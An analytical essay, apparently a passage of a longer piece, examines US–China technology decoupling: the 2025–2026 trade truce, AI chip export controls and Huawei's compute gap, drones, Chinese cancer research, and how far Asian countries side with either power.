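The 2023 essay supports his view better than the interview does. Its main lesson is that sanctions depend heavily on coalitions. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia had moved much of its reserves from dollars into currencies such as the euro and the yen. But Europe and Japan joined the sanctions, and Russia lost access to about $300 billion, nearly half of its foreign holdings. Feigenbaum and Szubin think the sanctions would have had "a fraction of the bite" without the allies, and that China has no comparable coalition to call on. Australia and Lithuania both withstood Chinese economic pressure with help from friendly countries.

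In 2025 the United States put tariffs on those same allies. Feigenbaum said a government trying to build a coalition against China would never have done so. If the United States was strongest when it acted with others, the administration did overestimate itself by acting alone and expecting similar results.

The essay discusses asset freezes, blacklists and payment systems, but not rare earths, which turned out to be the most important economic weapon two years later.

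### The truce of 2025 and 2026

China introduced export controls on certain rare earths in April 2025, during the tariff fight. After the London talks in June, Feigenbaum thought the Americans had a poor deal. He reckoned they would get back the rare earths and magnets they could buy before April, while American consumers paid a 55 percent tax on Chinese goods.

China widened its rare earth controls in October 2025 to include certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It paused the measures for a year after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. A summit in Washington in September 2026 extended the truce again, but CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026) stresses how short the extension was. On 9 November China prolonged the pause to 10 January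 2027.

The contents of the truce fit the picture of the two circles well. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, lists what each government is holding back:

- China has suspended its extra tariffs and port fees, its limits on exports to 16 American organisations, and the penalties it had placed on 11 other companies through its Unreliable Entity List.
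- The United States has suspended measures against China's maritime industry and a rule that would extend export controls to affiliates of companies already on its list.

Each government is offering to hold off temporarily on a measure that would hurt the other. Neither list includes an American promise to sell advanced technology or a Chinese promise to keep buying it.

The truce is weaker evidence that the Americans overestimated their leverage. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from three summits in 2026, while Xi's position had improved. But China keeps renewing the truce and leaving its own best weapon unused, which it would have little reason to do if American measures could not hurt it. Feigenbaum allowed for this in 2025, when he said that both sides had discovered weaknesses and that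 this ought to push them towards a deal.

Controls continued outside the truce. On 16 November 2026, a week after the extension, the US Commerce Department issued a new rule on AI chips. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. A *Wall Street Journal* report, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), lists the five as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The rule aims to stop Chinese customers from using chips in those countries remotely. The *Journal* linked its timing to a scandal around Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

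Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two holding hands and hugging briefly, but reports no settlement on AI chips or export controls.

The rule also complicates Feigenbaum's account. American officials would have little reason to stop Chinese customers from renting American chips in Malaysia if those customers no longer wanted them. In AI chips, at least, the overlap seems to have shrunk mainly because the United States refuses to sell. The Chinese government may want to replace American chips with domestic ones, but many Chinese companies would apparently still use American chips.

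### The case for controls

Defenders of controls can accept most of Feigenbaum's history and use it against his conclusions. Sullivan, who helped to shape the chip controls, rejects the charge that they backfired by pushing China to build its own industry. He writes that Chinese leaders had made chips a top priority and spent heavily on them before anyone contemplated the controls. Feigenbaum's argument that the drive for self-reliance goes back to the 1950s strongly supports Sullivan's point. If China was going to build its own chips anyway, selling it American ones would not have done much to dissuade it.

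Sullivan's positive case for the controls is that advanced chips provide the computing power AI needs, and he expects a lead in AI to speed up progress in nearly every other field of science and military power. Relaxing the controls, in his view, would voluntarily give up one of the most decisive advantages the United States and its allies have.

Sullivan also has an answer to the contradiction in Pence's speech. Like Pence, he sees no meaningful separation between civilian and military technology in China and thinks full decoupling unwise. But he ranks technologies, which Pence did not. Under his "small yard, high fence" formula, the government controls only the most sensitive technologies, and controls them tightly. Trade in farm goods and basic household products can continue because it benefits American families and gives the Chinese army very little.

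This makes the position consistent, but officials still have to decide which technologies belong in the yard. Sullivan includes advanced chips, some biotechnology equipment and American investment in Chinese quantum computing. He would add tariffs on Chinese electric cars and graded security rules for cranes, hobby drones and household appliances that rely on Chinese technology. He says that deciding which industries are strategic takes "judgment and discretion" and that another administration might choose differently, though he wants officials to publish their criteria. Even if each item is sensible on its own, a Chinese purchasing manager has to plan for what the restrictions may cover in five years, and will probably replace some American parts that no one meant to ban.

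Sullivan concedes that the United States cannot protect itself against Chinese retaliation in every critical good. He would start with the inputs whose loss would do the broadest and quickest damage and take longest to repair, and share the work with allies. He compares this to leaving an opponent with fewer high cards. Feigenbaum's example of circuit boards suggests that China has many sources of leverage, including some that nobody has been watching. The two agree about working with allies, and Sullivan complains that the Trump administration has undermined that co-operation.

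Feigenbaum and Sullivan's deepest disagreement comes from the different purposes a control can serve. Feigenbaum's remarks about leverage concern bargaining, where a restriction fails if the other side concedes nothing. Sullivan mainly wants to deny China computing power. A chip ban can do that for years without any Chinese concession, provided Chinese chips stay far enough behind, and nothing in the 2025 interview shows that it can't.

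The truce makes it harder to separate these purposes. The American affiliates rule would have made it harder for listed Chinese companies to buy through related firms. Suspending it in exchange for Chinese restraint may help keep rare earths moving, but the rule doesn't block any Chinese purchases while it is suspended.

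## Where he thinks a split is realistic and where it defeats its purpose

Feigenbaum finds it hard to generalise about how far Chinese technology lags, because Chinese industries differ so much. He told Pacific Polarity about a senior American official who objected only to China's high technology and would have been happy for the country to make socks and underwear forever. Feigenbaum replied that China had not been limited to those products since 1983.

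### What China makes well, and what it does not

Feigenbaum's favourite example of Chinese manufacturing is Shenzhen, where a company can repeatedly build and revise a prototype within a small area. He says nowhere else in the world can match it. A company that moves its assembly line to Vietnam loses the nearby suppliers who could deliver an altered part within days. It may also still be working with Chinese firms. By his account, much of what businesses call "China plus one", meaning a second production site outside China, consists of Chinese firms moving abroad and bringing their multinational partners along.

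Chinese drone makers added software to this hardware. Feigenbaum attributes DJI's lead in the drone market to how well it combined the two, often with help from multinationals. He thought its drones ran on Microsoft software, though he wasn't certain. Taiwan excels at hardware but has had less success with software, so a competitor to China in such products needs strong software as well as good factories.

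He rated China's supply chain for electric vehicles "much more successful" than the one for semiconductors. China's growth in batteries supports his view of electric vehicles. *Inside the Global Race to Erode a Battery Manufacturing Monopoly* (McBride, 2026) describes how China rose in about ten years from a marginal player to a major producer of everything to do with batteries.

Biotechnology has changed more recently. The first Chinese companies mostly did contract research for others, but Feigenbaum sees them becoming more inventive. He isn't surprised that a country of 1.4 billion people, with 26 or 27 percent of the world's cancer cases, is developing its own treatments. That share is slightly high, since the International Agency for Research on Cancer estimates that China had about 24 percent of new cases and 26 percent of deaths in 2022. He may have had deaths in mind, and either figure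 means an enormous number of patients.

### AI chips

Feigenbaum wants Americans to ask what they want from a scientific relationship with China, out of self-interest, and what they would lose without one. In the case of advanced AI chips, the American government wants to deny China computing power. Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips, but their government wants them to buy Chinese ones.

For a while the two governments compromised on the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy it after meeting Xi in 2025, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of that generation in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the shipments had stopped, but did not explain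 why. The Chinese government may be partly responsible. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Beijing has been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy domestic chips. If that is the reason, Chinese officials ended one of the last areas of Feigenbaum's overlap, against the wishes of many of their own companies.

Chinese suppliers are still far from replacing Nvidia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and used that to estimate that it was likely to be running about 113,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Those would have as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, or about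 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The estimate is rough, ranging from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of the range is about an eighth of Colossus 2.

The gap in production is wider still. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. One bottleneck is the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

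Cottier and Bye note that Huawei's documents indicate that the servers at the Inner Mongolian site are designed mainly for training and running large models. But to train their most advanced models, Chinese labs have relied on Nvidia chips that they smuggled in or rented abroad. Parekh, citing *The Information*, writes that Moonshot AI got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips from data centres outside China and has now scrapped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia.

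Feigenbaum's 2025 judgement that China was "not so successful" in semiconductors therefore still holds for AI chips. This is also the industry where a split looks most realistic, since the United States can withhold something that China cannot yet make in quantity. The benefit to Americans is less clear. DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that the American lead in models, then three to six months, could grow to nine if American labs also stopped Chinese labs from training on American models' outputs. Nine months is a fairly modest lead for a country whose main supplier produces twenty-five times as much computing power.

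### Drones

China is the seller in the drone trade. American farmers and fire departments want good, cheap drones, and DJI wants to sell to them, but American officials worry about what a Chinese drone might record and send back to China. Drones also have clear military uses. Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine have used hobby drones to find targets and drop explosives.

Export controls do little here because the Chinese army can buy drones at home. Refusing to buy Chinese drones would make Americans less dependent and protect some data, but it would hardly slow China down. It would also leave American buyers with more expensive or worse drones until someone built a rival to Shenzhen's network of suppliers. Feigenbaum says others have tried to do this and failed. A narrower ban, covering places such as military bases and power stations, would bring much of the security benefit with far less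 harm to buyers. Sullivan's graded rules for hobby drones roughly follow this reasoning.

### Cancer drugs

Feigenbaum thinks Americans would lose the most by opting out of Chinese life sciences. He jokes that if Chinese scientists cured cancer, half of Washington would call it awful and assume they had stolen the technology or faked the trials. He has lost a relative to cancer and says a treatment "wouldn't have been the worst thing in the world". He fears new treatments will spread through China and poorer countries while the United States stays out. American patients would go without existing drugs, and American scientists would miss the chance to help develop them.

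He accepts part of the dual-use objection, since the fast computers used in biomedicine also have military uses. His opponents could add that laboratory methods that help to design a drug may also help to design a pathogen, that joint trials can expose patients' genetic data, and that relying on medicines from China gives it another export to withhold.

These are reasons to be careful about equipment, data and sole suppliers, but they are much weaker reasons to refuse a finished drug, because the Chinese military learns nothing when an American patient takes it. The weak point in Feigenbaum's case is the evidence, since he predicts a loss but names no Chinese treatment that Americans have been denied.

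### Countries that will not choose

A split would require other countries to side with one power or the other, and Feigenbaum thinks most of Asia won't. Asian governments want growth, jobs, skills and sustainability, and he thinks very few would turn down what China offers in all these areas. He told Pacific Polarity that Americans treat technology, investment and even exchanges between people as national security matters. Malaysians don't, he said, and even the Vietnamese, who are wary of China, don't necessarily do so.

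His main example is the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. In 2016 Barack Obama argued for it partly by warning that China would write the region's rules if the United States did not. Trump then withdrew the United States. By Obama's reasoning, China should have stepped in, but the eleven remaining countries completed the agreement themselves, and neither power is a party to it.

Feigenbaum therefore expects many overlapping sets of rules, written by coalitions that change with the subject. India and South Korea each have their own strict rules about keeping data inside the country. Vietnam might choose the United States as its partner against outside threats, but it buys surveillance equipment from China and works with Chinese police on internal security. Hu (2026) sees a similar pattern in US–China trade, which increasingly passes through third countries in a region tied to both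 Chinese and Western production networks. Eric Schmidt read the trend differently, writing in his foreword to Bateman that his own prediction of a split internet had already come halfway true by 2022.

The trade agreement is a good answer to Obama but proves less about China than it seems to. China belongs to another large Asian trade pact, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, and the United States does not, so rules that leave out the Americans sometimes include China.

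In his April 2026 essay on the Iran war, Feigenbaum gave more evidence that Asian governments follow their own priorities. Indonesia was considering cutting a day from its free meals programme to save money while Washington debated whether the war had weakened China. When Trump told Asian importers that the Strait of Hormuz was now their problem, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam sought their own arrangements with Iran. The Philippines did so even though Feigenbaum had named it a year earlier as one of the few countries close to Washington's view of the region.

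AI chips are the hardest case for his argument. After the American chip rule of November 2026, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in ChinaTechNews' *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026). Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in the region's data centres, according to 박's *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (2026). The Malaysian government responded by considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of powerful chips.

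These countries cannot simply turn to China instead. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). A government can refuse to choose between the two powers in cars and phone networks, where both have something to sell it, but in AI chips Malaysia largely has to accept American rules for now.

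### How far others would go

Oren Cass and Gabriela Rodriguez, of the conservative think tank American Compass, want to go much further than Feigenbaum. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay excerpted in American Compass' *Why Economic De-Risking Is Not Enough*, they argue that a free-market economy and a state-controlled one are incompatible, and that the United States must break from China or be corrupted by it. American Compass' *A Hard Break from China* (2023) sets out the programme:

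- ban Chinese entities from buying American companies and real estate;
- ban American companies from joint ventures in China and from transferring technology there;
- end China's normal trade status and use tariffs to push supply chains elsewhere;
- stop money passing between American and Chinese research institutions.

This argument hardly depends on dual-use technology. American Compass holds that Chinese economic influence would be corrosive even if China disarmed, because companies that depend on the Chinese market end up serving the Chinese government, as when film studios censor themselves. Feigenbaum's cancer example would therefore do little to persuade the argument's supporters. They concede that nearly every step would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but think sovereignty is worth the economic loss. The size of that loss depends partly on third countries. If Asian governments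 keep trading with China, Americans lose from the break while China keeps most of its other customers.

Others want to decouple selectively. Bateman took a middle position in 2022 and thought Washington more likely to restrict too much than too little. McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, warns that a sharp decoupling would cost American companies more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. He adds that the democracies could not isolate even the much smaller Russian economy after 2022. He would cut China off completely from the most sophisticated AI chips and bar Chinese military and intelligence officers from studying in the United States. But he would keep some contact between American and Chinese AI researchers.

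This is close to Feigenbaum's position and has the same problem. McFaul also wants to stop all research collaborations that help modernise the Chinese military, and an anxious official could apply that description to much of biology.

Christensen (2023), in *Mutually Assured Disruption*, makes a different argument against broad decoupling, that it would make war more likely. He notes that no war between states has broken out in East Asia since China invaded Vietnam in 1979, despite disputed islands, old grievances and China's rapid rise, and he credits this partly to cross-border production chains. His best evidence is Taiwan. About 70 percent of its exports to the mainland are electronics and telecommunications goods, which mainland factories need, and when Beijing wants to punish Taiwan, it tends to target fruit and soft drinks instead.

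Christensen admits that his larger claim is difficult to prove, and Russia invaded Ukraine despite its gas trade with Europe. The Taiwanese example is more persuasive because it shows trade limiting what Beijing does. But it also suggests that the restraint will weaken as China learns to make those parts itself, and Feigenbaum expects China to keep trying whatever the United States decides. Christensen accepts limited controls and thinks China has arguably done more than the United States to erode the ties.

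Some links have meanwhile grown. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, thinks the usual account of decoupling misses strong forces pulling the two economies back together. The examples in Sinica Podcast's *Kyle Chan on the Great Reversal in Global Technology Flows* include the Chinese robot maker Unitree and Waymo, the American driverless-taxi company, which uses vehicles from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. Chinese programmers, in turn, still want American coding tools such as GitHub. Feigenbaum thought the overlap was nearly empty in 2025, but he considered only technology going from America to China. The overlap is fuller if it includes what Americans want from China.

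### Telling the sensitive from the ordinary

Feigenbaum says that Americans have not worked out how to separate the parts of the debate that concern security from the parts that mostly don't, and he does not give officials a test for deciding which technologies to restrict. His examples show why sorting technologies by field fails, since a cancer researcher and a weapons designer may want the same computer.

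The November chip rule bases its licence requirement on customer, quantity and use. Data centres need a licence when they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). 박 gives a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips and notes a conditional exemption for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use. A small Chinese biotech company could presumably stay under the limit.

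An official can apply such a rule without knowing anything about cancer, so it is far easier to use than anything Feigenbaum proposes. His question about what Americans would lose becomes useful for requests above the threshold. If a Chinese laboratory wanted a thousand chips to search for a cancer drug, the data centre would need a licence, and the official handling the application would have to decide how much a possible treatment was worth.
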